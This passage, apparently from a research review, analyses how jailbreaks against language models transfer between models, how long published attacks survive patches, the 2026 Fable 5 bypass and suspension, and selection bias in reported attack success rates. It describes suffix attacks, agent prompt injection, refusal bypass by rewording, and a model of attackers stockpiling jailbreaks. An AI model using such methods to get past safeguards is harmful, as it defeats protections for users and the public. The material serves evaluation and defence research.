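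| | Before the fix | After an exact-text patch | After a method-level patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Fresh variants of the method | 40% | 38% | 5% |
| An unrelated method | 45% | 44% | 44% |

Researchers need to measure the variants' success rate before the fix as well as after it. People usually publish prompts that worked, so new variants are likely to start with a lower rate. If the variants succeeded 38% of the time after the fix, comparing that only with the original 50% would make the fix look like a partial success. The unrelated method shows whether the provider made the model harder to attack in general. The test should also include harmless questions, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every variant.

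*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea that a few examples can be enough for a method-level patch. The researchers gave several defences one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar jailbreaks per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defences learned from these. The researchers tested each defence on new attacks that used the same strategies and on altered versions, such as ones with a different cipher or misspelled sensitive words.

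The best defence was a filter, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the generated jailbreaks. It cut the success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for the altered ones. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% in an altered form. Another defence, which used text patterns written by a language model, also reduced the success of the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. Testing only the original strategies would have made the two defences look more alike than they were.

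Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves, and a real attacker might change the original jailbreak more than they did. They also started from jailbreaks known to work, which a provider would first have to find. Still, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite this kind of result against Google's position that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several fields.

Later studies also found that filters can adapt quickly. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an existing filter stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind missing from its training data. The paper's new filter stopped all the jailbreaks in the test after a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that its developers retrain when new threats appear in their traffic. On one type of political misinformation, its score rose from 22 to 99 out of 100 after two rounds of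 retraining. It also scored 92 to 97 on recreations of three published jailbreak methods, although the developers hadn't trained it on those recreations.

The developers ran these tests on their own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters for commercial models, warns that relying only on synthetic tests can produce a filter that suits a limited set of cases, and it recommends regular attacks by people as well. It also reports that faults in the surrounding software could allow jailbreaks, so a rate that fell after a patch can rise again without any new attack.

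### A design that could attribute a fall to disclosure

Even a sharp fall in the transfer rate after publication doesn't prove that publication caused it, because the provider may have released an unrelated update in the same week. A stronger design includes dated retests before and after publication, plus two controls: a group of attacks that nobody publishes and an open-weight model that the researchers run on their own computers.

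Suppose the reader has 40 methods for getting endings out of B, publishes 20 chosen at random, and tests all 40 every week for two months before and after publication.

| | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods on B | 50% | 12% | −38 |
| Unpublished methods on B | 48% | 38% | −10 |
| Published methods on the open-weight model | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| Unpublished methods on the open-weight model | 59% | 57% | −2 |

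Write $P$ for the success rate of the published methods on B and $U$ for that of the unpublished ones. The estimated effect of publication is

$$(P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}})-(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}) = -38-(-10) = -28 \text{ points}.$$

The unpublished methods lost 10 points without any publicity, so ordinary updates or changes in the test probably explain about that much of the published group's fall too. The 2-point fall on the open-weight model suggests a change in the judge or the test code. If only the published methods had fallen there, the judge would likely have changed how it scores answers to those prompts. The weekly results from before publication can show whether the two groups were already moving in parallel.

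It is better to randomise whole methods than individual prompts. If half the wordings of each method were public and the other half secret, a method-level patch would stop both halves, and the estimated effect would be close to zero. Randomising by method leaves a sample of only 40, however many prompts each method contains. If the change varied between methods with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about −47 to −9 points.

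Unpublished attacks aren't necessarily secret, since every test sends them to the provider. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The reader could hold back some of the unpublished methods until the last retest. If these work much more often than the ones B received every week, the provider probably learned the others from the tests.

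To separate the effect of telling the provider from the effect of telling everyone, the study would need a third group of attacks that researchers report to the provider but don't publish. Withholding a dangerous jailbreak from the provider just to have a control group would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead report all the serious attacks within a short period, in random order, and use those not yet reported as the control group.

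### Half-life

Researchers can summarise how long published attacks last by their *half-life*, the time after which half of them have stopped working. Let $S(t)$ be the share of attacks that still work $t$ days after publication, out of those that worked on the day of publication. If each attack has the same constant chance of stopping every day, then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the half-life in days. With a half-life of 30 days, 50% of the attacks still work after 30 days, 25% after 60 and 12.5% after 90. The formula also works in reverse. If 40 of 100 attacks still work after 60 days, the half-life is $60/\log_2(100/40)$, or about 45 days.

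A constant chance of stopping is a strong assumption, because one patch can stop many attacks at once. Suppose 50 attacks all work until day 40, when a single filter stops 45 of them. On day 60, 10% still work, and the formula gives a half-life of 18 days, even though all 50 still worked on day 18. A plot of $S(t)$ would show the sudden drop. The 45 failures also share one cause, so they provide much less evidence about the next patch than 45 independent failures would.

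Random variation in a model's answers can make an attack appear to have a half-life even when the model hasn't changed. If an attack works on 80% of tries and the experimenter tries it once a week, it will first fail after five weeks on average. Counting the first failure as the point where the attack stopped working would give a half-life of about three weeks. With five tries a week, all five would fail only about once in 3,000 weeks.

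Frequent checks also date a change more precisely. Monthly retests show only that an attack stopped working at some point in the month. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Claude Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute on the evening Anthropic withdrew it. The last reply came at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time, and the next attempt failed at 6:59. A similar script could send a fixed set of attacks every day.

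### Attacks that still work when the study ends

If an attack still works on the last day, we know only that it lasted at least that long. The experimenter must therefore treat it as censored, like a request that never succeeded within the attempt budget.

Suppose the reader follows ten attacks for 90 days. Six stop working after 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 days, and four still work at the end. If the chance of stopping is constant, the half-life is

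$$h = \ln 2 \times \frac{\text{total days the attacks were observed working}}{\text{number that stopped}}.$$

| Treatment of the four remaining attacks | Calculation | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.693 × 240 ÷ 6 | 28 days |
| Count them as stopping on day 90 | 0.693 × 600 ÷ 10 | 42 days |
| Treat them as censored | 0.693 × 600 ÷ 6 | 69 days |

Only the last calculation fits the data, since a half-life of 69 days predicts that about 41% of the attacks will still work on day 90. Leaving out the survivors removes the attacks that lasted longest, which makes the provider look much quicker at fixing jailbreaks than it is. The correct estimate is still very uncertain because only six attacks stopped working, and its 95% interval runs from about 32 to 189 days.

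Attacks may also leave a study for other reasons. If the provider retires the snapshot on day 50, an attack that still worked is censored that day, because the model became unavailable before anyone stopped the attack. An attack published ten days before the end of the study contributes only ten days of observation.

Researchers make the opposite mistake when they collect old jailbreaks that still work and follow them from then on. The short-lived attacks had stopped working before the study began, so their estimate of the half-life will be too long. They can avoid this by measuring every attack's lifetime from its publication date and including attacks that fail at the first test.

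### A detector that doesn't change

The best evidence with known dates comes from testing an unchanged filter against changing attacks. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) mixed about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023 with 19,650 harmless prompts. They trained a detector on the first month of data and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

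Retraining largely solved the problem. A detector retrained every week caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for one that was never retrained, when both wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. The weekly version learned from its own verdicts and did as well as one trained on the correct labels. This works if jailbreaks change slowly enough for last week's detector to label this week's attacks correctly. Against two automated attack methods missing from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that got harmful answers.

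A second approach did better on those attacks, catching 51% and 79% of the same prompts. It took prompts that had produced harmful answers, replaced the harmful question with ten others, and checked whether the rest of the text got the model to answer those too. A provider could use it to find new methods that nobody has reported.

Piet and colleagues kept the detector fixed and let the attacks change, so the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% is better evidence of how quickly a patch goes out of date. It doesn't measure how long a published jailbreak keeps working, because estimating that half-life requires fixed attacks and a provider that can respond. The result also depends on attackers not knowing about the detector, and attackers who did might get past it sooner.

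Most of the sample is simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 texts on a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. The researchers drew ten texts a day, giving more weight to those with many votes or fast-growing support, and added a different harmful question to each. A text entered the sample on the day it gained the most votes, which may be well after its first publication. The dates therefore track estimated popularity, and they can't give the time from disclosure to a fix.

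### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported bypass led to the withdrawal of a widely used model, and the fix arrived within three weeks. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), except for the June 11 warning. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites several media reports for that one.

| Date (2026) | Event |
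|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive warns US officials about a bypass that Amazon's researchers found |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from using both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new filter |

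Fortune (2026) reported that, before imposing the restrictions, the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Nolan describes two accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive refused. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the US commerce secretary confirmed that the government later eased the restrictions.

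People still disagree about whether the bypass was a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned the answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that Anthropic couldn't block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

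Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what counts as the request. If the request was to find the flaws, Fable 5 refused it in one wording and effectively complied in another, which fits the usual definition of a jailbreak. If repairing code is a separate and legitimate request, the model did what it should. Sacks called it a jailbreak. Anthropic first described it as a potential narrow jailbreak, and later placed it in its least serious category, for bypasses that reach only tasks the company blocks as a precaution.

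Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In one case, Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was comparing Fable 5 with other models, whereas net transfer compares a model under attack with the same model without the attack. A bypass can therefore raise a model's compliance from 0% to 100% without giving attackers anything they couldn't get from another model.

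Anthropic reports that the new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It doesn't give the number of cases, a rate from before the fix or a separate rate for new variants, so the figure doesn't show how far the patch reaches beyond the reported technique. The filter seems to cover more than the exact text, because Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which a filter that recognised only Amazon's wording would rarely do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center found both extraordinarily strong, but the announcement includes no success rates from those tests.

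Sharma (2026), in *Fable 5 still helps plan cyberattacks after its big comeback, researcher claims*, reports an outside retest of a different technique, in which Alec Armbruster got help planning an attack on internet-connected devices both before the suspension and on July 1, with no apparent change. That would fit a patch aimed at one behaviour. But it is one person's result, obtained through another company's access to the model, and nobody had confirmed it when Sharma wrote.

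A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made a separate and much more public jailbreak claim soon after the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Fable 5 passes some blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so anyone measuring how often attacks on Fable 5 succeed has to record which model produced each answer.

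Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, attributes the government's order to Pliny's post, unlike Anthropic and the press reports. Hall's company, 0DIN, buys jailbreaks from researchers and tries its whole collection on new models. It counted 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is a minimum, because the suspension cut the test short. Without the number of jailbreaks tried on each model, we can't convert these counts into rates.

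The episode also can't be used to estimate a half-life. The public learned roughly how Amazon's technique worked from Anthropic's statement announcing the suspension, which Willison quoted about an hour before losing access to the model. The technique was therefore both public and usable on an unpatched Fable 5 for only part of one evening. The 19 days of suspension don't count as time the technique survived, and the model returned with the new filter in place.

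Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement, publish once the timing is agreed, and warn other companies about the same jailbreak. They also want an independent organisation to collect reports and publish how long each model's provider takes to fix the jailbreaks. Those figures would supply the missing dates if they included jailbreaks that providers hadn't yet fixed.

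## Selected examples and whether published rates can be reproduced

Researchers also choose which results to publish, and that choice can change a reported transfer rate as much as a patch can.

### Where selection enters

Selection can affect a published rate at several points:

- *The suffix or run.* Many automatic attacks start from random text and give a different result each time, so a researcher can run one ten times and report the best.
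- *The stopping point.* Zou and colleagues found that the transfer rate of a nonsense suffix rose during the first half of its tuning and then began to fall, probably because the suffix had become too specialised for its source models. Picking the step that does best on the target would inflate the rate. Zou and colleagues avoided this by taking the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models.
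- *The targets shown.* A paper may test targets that resemble the source, or leave out those on which the attack failed.
- *The screenshots.* One harmful answer proves that a success is possible, but it looks the same whether the attack works on 2% of requests or 90%.
- *The papers that get written.* Suppose 20 teams each test an attack with a true transfer rate of 20% on 50 requests. About one team will see a rate of 30% or more by chance. If only that team publishes, the literature will contain a single rate that is at least 10 points too high.

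### The best of ten suffixes

Suppose a researcher builds ten suffixes on model A, each of which truly transfers to model B 20% of the time, and tests them all on the same 50 requests. Each suffix will work on 10 of the 50 requests on average, but some will do better by luck. The best of the ten will work on about 14.5 requests on average, or 29%.

For $k$ suffixes with the same true rate $p$, tested on $n$ requests, the expected best rate is approximately

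$$p + m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $m_k$ is the expected highest value among $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With a true rate of 20%, the expected best rates are:

| Suffixes tried | 50 requests | 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 22% |
| 10 | 29% | 23% |
| 100 | 35% | 25% |

The calculation assumes that all requests are equally hard. If the same ten requests always succeeded and the other 40 always failed, every suffix would score 20% and picking the best one would not raise the rate. Real requests fall between these two cases, so the inflation is usually smaller than the table shows.

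The remedy is to choose the suffix on one set of requests and report its rate on another, as with the best cell in a transfer matrix. In the example, the winning suffix would score 20% on average on the new requests. A researcher who chooses the suffix by its results on A doesn't need to split the requests, because luck on B didn't affect the choice.

Testing the chosen suffix on new requests removes the effect of lucky selection, but that suffix may still be better than a typical one. If five of the ten suffixes have a true transfer rate of 10% and the other five have a rate of 30%, the chosen suffix will score close to 30% on new requests. That is the right rate for an attacker who can test all ten first, but someone who runs the method once should expect 20%. A paper should therefore report both the average over all runs and the best suffix's rate on new requests. Nguyen and colleagues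 also recommend reporting how the researchers selected candidates and how much results varied between complete runs.

Meade and colleagues ran one of Zou and colleagues' direct attacks on Llama 2 7B three times, producing three suffixes. The best suffix worked on 59.7% of new requests, but the average was 38.0%. If all three had a true rate of 38%, the best would score about 42% on average, so most of the gap probably reflects real differences between the suffixes. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for a single suffix in the same kind of test.

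### Auditing the 2023 suffix results

Zou and colleagues' transfer table is one of the best-known results on jailbreaks. They built suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and tested the suffixes on 388 requests that they hadn't used for tuning.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
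| Simple hand-written addition | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The suffixes clearly had a real effect. On GPT-3.5, plain requests succeeded 1.8% of the time, and adding a single suffix raised the rate to 47.4%. Luck in choosing suffixes explains very little of this increase. With 388 requests, picking the better of two equally good suffixes adds less than two percentage points on average.

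In the last row, an attack counts as a success if any of four suffixes works, so 86.6% is the rate for an attacker with up to four tries. For PaLM 2, the researchers also drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Its 66.0% rate may therefore involve up to 32 answers per request, compared with at most four for GPT-4.

The suffixes often succeeded on the same requests. If the three in the middle rows had succeeded on GPT-4 independently, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests. The combined rate was 46.9%, even though it included a fourth suffix.

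The paper's text doesn't always match its table. It gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place, but "up to 84%" for the two models in another. In a chart of results for the open models, the main bars are the best of three suffixes according to the text, but averages according to the caption. Anyone who quotes these results should say which version they are using.

The table shows that even with four suffixes, the attack worked on only about eight of the 388 requests to Claude 2 (2.1%). Someone who saw only the paper's opening figure could easily think that Claude 2 was as exposed as ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. The figure shows screenshots of harmful answers from all four models, and its caption says that the attack "consistently circumvents" their safety training. The Claude 2 screenshot also required an extra step that a person added to the conversation by hand. The paper describes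 that step and reports the 2.1% in its introduction.

The high rate on GPT-3.5 may also be due to the choice of source model. Vicuna's developers trained it on answers from ChatGPT, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and suggest testing it by training similar copies of other closed models. They caution against concluding from the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 that newer models are more robust.

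### Testing the same method on more models

Meade and colleagues used the same method to build three suffixes for each of three groups of source models from the 2023 paper. They tested the suffixes on 13 open models and reported the average across the three suffixes in each group, after subtracting each model's baseline and setting negative differences to zero. Their judge was a model trained to recognise harmful text, not a list of refusal phrases.

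The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average success rate was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. These zeros are more convincing because the researchers had tuned the suffixes on the same 25 requests they used in this test, which should have helped the attack. Still, zero successes on only 25 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

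The three models with a zero average had all been trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes generally transferred better to models fine-tuned only on example answers, though they transferred poorly to one such model, OpenChat. The kind of training can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also used preference optimisation for GPT-3.5, and suffixes transferred to it.

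Suffixes built on preference-optimised models also transferred poorly, but this is weaker evidence. Two of the three suffixes built on both Llama 2 models failed even on those models, so their failure on other models is little evidence about whether working attacks transfer.

Meade and colleagues also reproduced part of the original result. They rebuilt suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, tested them on the 388 requests and used the original kind of judge. Their rates were similar or higher on the four open models that appeared in both studies, and they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

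They left closed models out of their main analysis because providers may have patched the models against such suffixes without telling anyone, and because outsiders don't know which filters and system prompts the services use. The concern about patches was reasonable, since Zou and colleagues had informed the providers before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. The weak transfer to GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that the 2023 rate was wrong.

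The stricter judge probably explains part of the difference between the papers. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the same suffix method on three open models, the average success rate was 66% with a keyword rule, 27% with a detailed rubric and 21% with a trained classifier. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that checking for refusal phrases greatly overstates success compared with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers. But Meade and colleagues got similar rates when they used the original judge on the models the studies shared, so the choice of targets probably matters too.

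Zou and colleagues' results support the claim that automatically built suffixes could transfer to several closed models in 2023, with high success on GPT-3.5, but they don't give the rate for a typical new suffix on a typical model. Meade and colleagues' results support the claim that a new suffix from this method often fails on other models, especially preference-optimised open ones. Meade and colleagues explicitly do not claim that transfer to those models is impossible, and their results don't show that it is.

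### Later tests of suffix transfer

In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a lightly modified version of the suffix method three times on each of two source models, using 200 requests and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Study | Source model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
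| Zou and colleagues, one suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, average of three runs | Llama 3 8B | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, average of three runs | Llama 2 7B | 57.3% | 6.7% |
| *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* | Apparently Llama 2 | 15.5% | 17.0% |

The studies used different snapshots, requests and judges, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But Yang and colleagues found transfer to GPT-3.5 from two source models that weren't built as copies of it, so it is hard to dismiss the transfer as an effect of Vicuna's training on ChatGPT answers.

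The three runs on Llama 3 varied widely. Their average rate on GPT-3.5 was 46.8%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points, so the highest rate must have been at least 57%. A paper that published only its best run would have reported a rate at least 10 points above the average.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* reports that the attack succeeded more often on GPT-4 (17.0%) than on Llama 2 (9.0%), and interprets this as a sign of shared weaknesses. If both tests used the same requests, though, at least 8 of GPT-4's 17 percentage points came from requests on which the attack had failed on Llama 2. The transfer table also has no row for plain requests, and GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of those in the 2023 study.

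Ball and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much individual suffixes differ. They built 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four small open models. When they tried the suffixes on other requests to the same model, some worked on many requests and others on hardly any. Some failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. In a statistical model, the similarity between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation. Adding differences among individual requests and among individual suffixes raised this to 61–79%. When a single suffix represents the method, the result can therefore depend heavily on which suffix is chosen.

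They also found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than in the other direction, so a paper that reported only one direction would leave out this difference.

More recent models seem to resist these suffixes better. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used the method to hide instructions in data that an AI agent reads. They built the attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B and tested transfer only with attacks that had worked on it at least once. They used a program, not a judge, to confirm that the agent had carried out the attacker's action, so a mere promise to act did not count as success.

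The attacks worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test kept only attacks that worked on the source, which should have favoured transfer, so the low rates are quite strong evidence against transfer from this source. But the test covered only 20 combinations of task and attack goal, and making an agent carry out an exact action is harder than getting a chatbot to answer a harmful question.

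A low rate may also mean that the attack method is weak. Yang and colleagues changed the search objective so that it no longer forces the source model to answer in one exact form. The average transfer rate from Llama 3 to seven targets rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, although the rate on GPT-4 rose only to 13.5%.

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports an even larger difference. A standard suffix never transferred to a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, but a suffix from a stronger method, which uses versions of the source model saved during its training, transferred 63.9% of the time. The standard suffix's failure therefore didn't show that the target was safe. However, the source and target were related models with similar defences, and the stronger method's suffixes transferred 0% of the time when they were built on Mistral or Qwen models, which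 are very different from the target.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

Doubts about suffix transfer don't mean that published jailbreak rates are generally wrong. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from jailbreak papers as working code. They had the original code for 22 and only the papers for the other eight. For each attack, they chose one result from the paper, usually for the newest GPT model in its main table, and matched the target, requests, settings and judge as closely as they could.

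The rebuilt and published rates differed by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ignoring direction, and the gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points. With direction included, the average gap was only +0.26 points because positive and negative gaps cancel out.

The reproduced rates agree closely with the published ones. If two teams test the same attack, with a true success rate of 85%, on separate random sets of 50 requests, their results will differ by about 6 points on average by chance alone. Many of the original papers tested more than 50 requests, so chance may not explain all of the observed gaps, but few of the gaps are large.

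The procedure also favoured agreement with the published rates. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, another AI agent looked for mistakes and revised the code. The researchers kept the new version only if its rate was at least as high. Revisions to six attacks reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Nobody reworked the four attacks that beat their published rates by more than 10 points, although coding differences could have caused those gaps too. For the attack with the largest overshoot, the rebuilt code handled failed tries better than the original.

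Without the reworking, the average gap across all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. The overall conclusion would be much the same, but the average gap is close to zero partly because only shortfalls were fixed. A fairer procedure would check large gaps in both directions and judge each correction by how closely it follows the paper instead of by its success rate.

Access to the original code can make a large difference to a rebuilt attack's success rate. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%. One attack gained 48.6 points. The researchers chose some of the five because the rebuilt versions had beaten the published rates by the most, so the typical benefit may be smaller. But if an attempt to reproduce a rate from a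 paper's text fails, the paper may have left out important details.

The study doesn't cover suffix attacks like those of Zou and colleagues, because its system can't yet run attacks that need a model's weights. The study also compares success on the target named in each paper, and many of the attacks use feedback from that target. The close agreement is therefore evidence about attack success rates in general, but not about how well attacks transfer.

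### Why a reproduced rate may not support a general claim

Suppose someone finds a framing that works on chatbot B 60% of the time and never works on nine other chatbots. Anyone who repeats the test on B will get about 60%, but it would be wrong to claim that the framing works on chatbots in general, because the average over all ten is 6%. Only testing other chatbots would reveal that mistake.

In Fang and colleagues' data, a rebuilt version of an attack called JAIL-CON-CIT had a 90.6% success rate on GPT-4o, close to the published 92.0%. The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. JAIL-CON-CIT scored 100% on Qwen3-14B and 94% on GPT-5.1 but 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. Another attack, EquaCode, had also come close to or beaten its published rate on GPT-4o, but its rates on the ten models ranged from 2% to 100%.

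The same thing can happen when researchers generalise about a target. GPT-OSS-120B had an average attack success rate of only 9%, and 15 of the 30 attacks never worked on it. Someone who tested only those 15 would conclude that the model was nearly impossible to jailbreak, but an attack called Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time.

This also explains how the studies by Zou and colleagues and by Meade and colleagues can both be right. Other researchers could reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5. But Zou and colleagues also described transfer as "pervasive across the models we studied", and many readers took this to mean that suffixes work on almost any model. The additional tests contradict that belief but do not contradict the rates for GPT-3.5.

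Some of the disagreement is about wording. Zou and colleagues call a suffix "universal" if it works on many requests, and "transferable" if it works on other models. Meade and colleagues used "universal" for transfer across models in the title of their paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They found that successful suffixes often worked on new requests, at least on the more vulnerable models, which supports calling them universal in the original sense. The published version has a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and describes transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

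### Attacks that never reach a published study

So far, selection has mostly made attacks look stronger than they are, but it can also make them look weaker if the strongest attacks stay secret. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks transfer to model B 60% of the time and the other 80 transfer 10% of the time, for an average of 20%. If the owners of the 20 strong attacks keep them secret, published tests will show an average of 10%.

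*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, uses a simple model to explain why attackers might do this. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to discover and fix it. An attacker who waits may be able to use it on a more capable model, but it may stop working in the meantime. If the jailbreak has a half-life of $h$ months and a model's capabilities double every $\tau$ months, the expected value of waiting $w$ months is

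$$U(w) = 2^{-w/h}\left(1+\frac{w}{\tau}\right).$$

The first factor is the probability that the jailbreak still works. The second is its value if it does, compared with using it today. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

$$w^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right).$$

The essay uses a doubling time of about 4.3 months, based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. At that rate, waiting benefits the attacker only if the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months, which makes the jailbreak worth about 1.9 times as much on average as it would be if used immediately.

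The result depends heavily on the half-life, which nobody has measured for secret jailbreaks. The essay cites an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for about five years, but a jailbreak also has to keep working when the provider replaces the whole model. Many of the public jailbreak prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 in June 2023 had stopped working by November. Secret jailbreaks might last longer, since the provider has no examples to learn from.

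The model also assumes that each capability doubling adds the same amount of value, and that the attacker benefits from the jailbreak only once. An attacker who could use it quietly now and still use it later would have less reason to wait. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. It also suggests that some skilled attackers haven't started looking for jailbreaks because current models aren't useful enough to them. Published rates would miss the attacks those people could build, even if nobody were withholding jailbreaks.

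Bounty programmes' confidentiality agreements prevent people who find jailbreaks for the most dangerous requests from including them in a transfer study without permission. Some skilled testers may also refuse to join the programmes because of these agreements.

Companies also have an incentive to publish selectively. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, but that admitting to a successful universal jailbreak would hurt their reputation. Readers may therefore hear only about the bounties that nobody won.

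Publishing totals would reduce this problem without revealing any prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model and how severe they are. To calculate transfer rates, the organisation would also need to try every submitted jailbreak on the other companies' models and publish how many fail and how many succeed.
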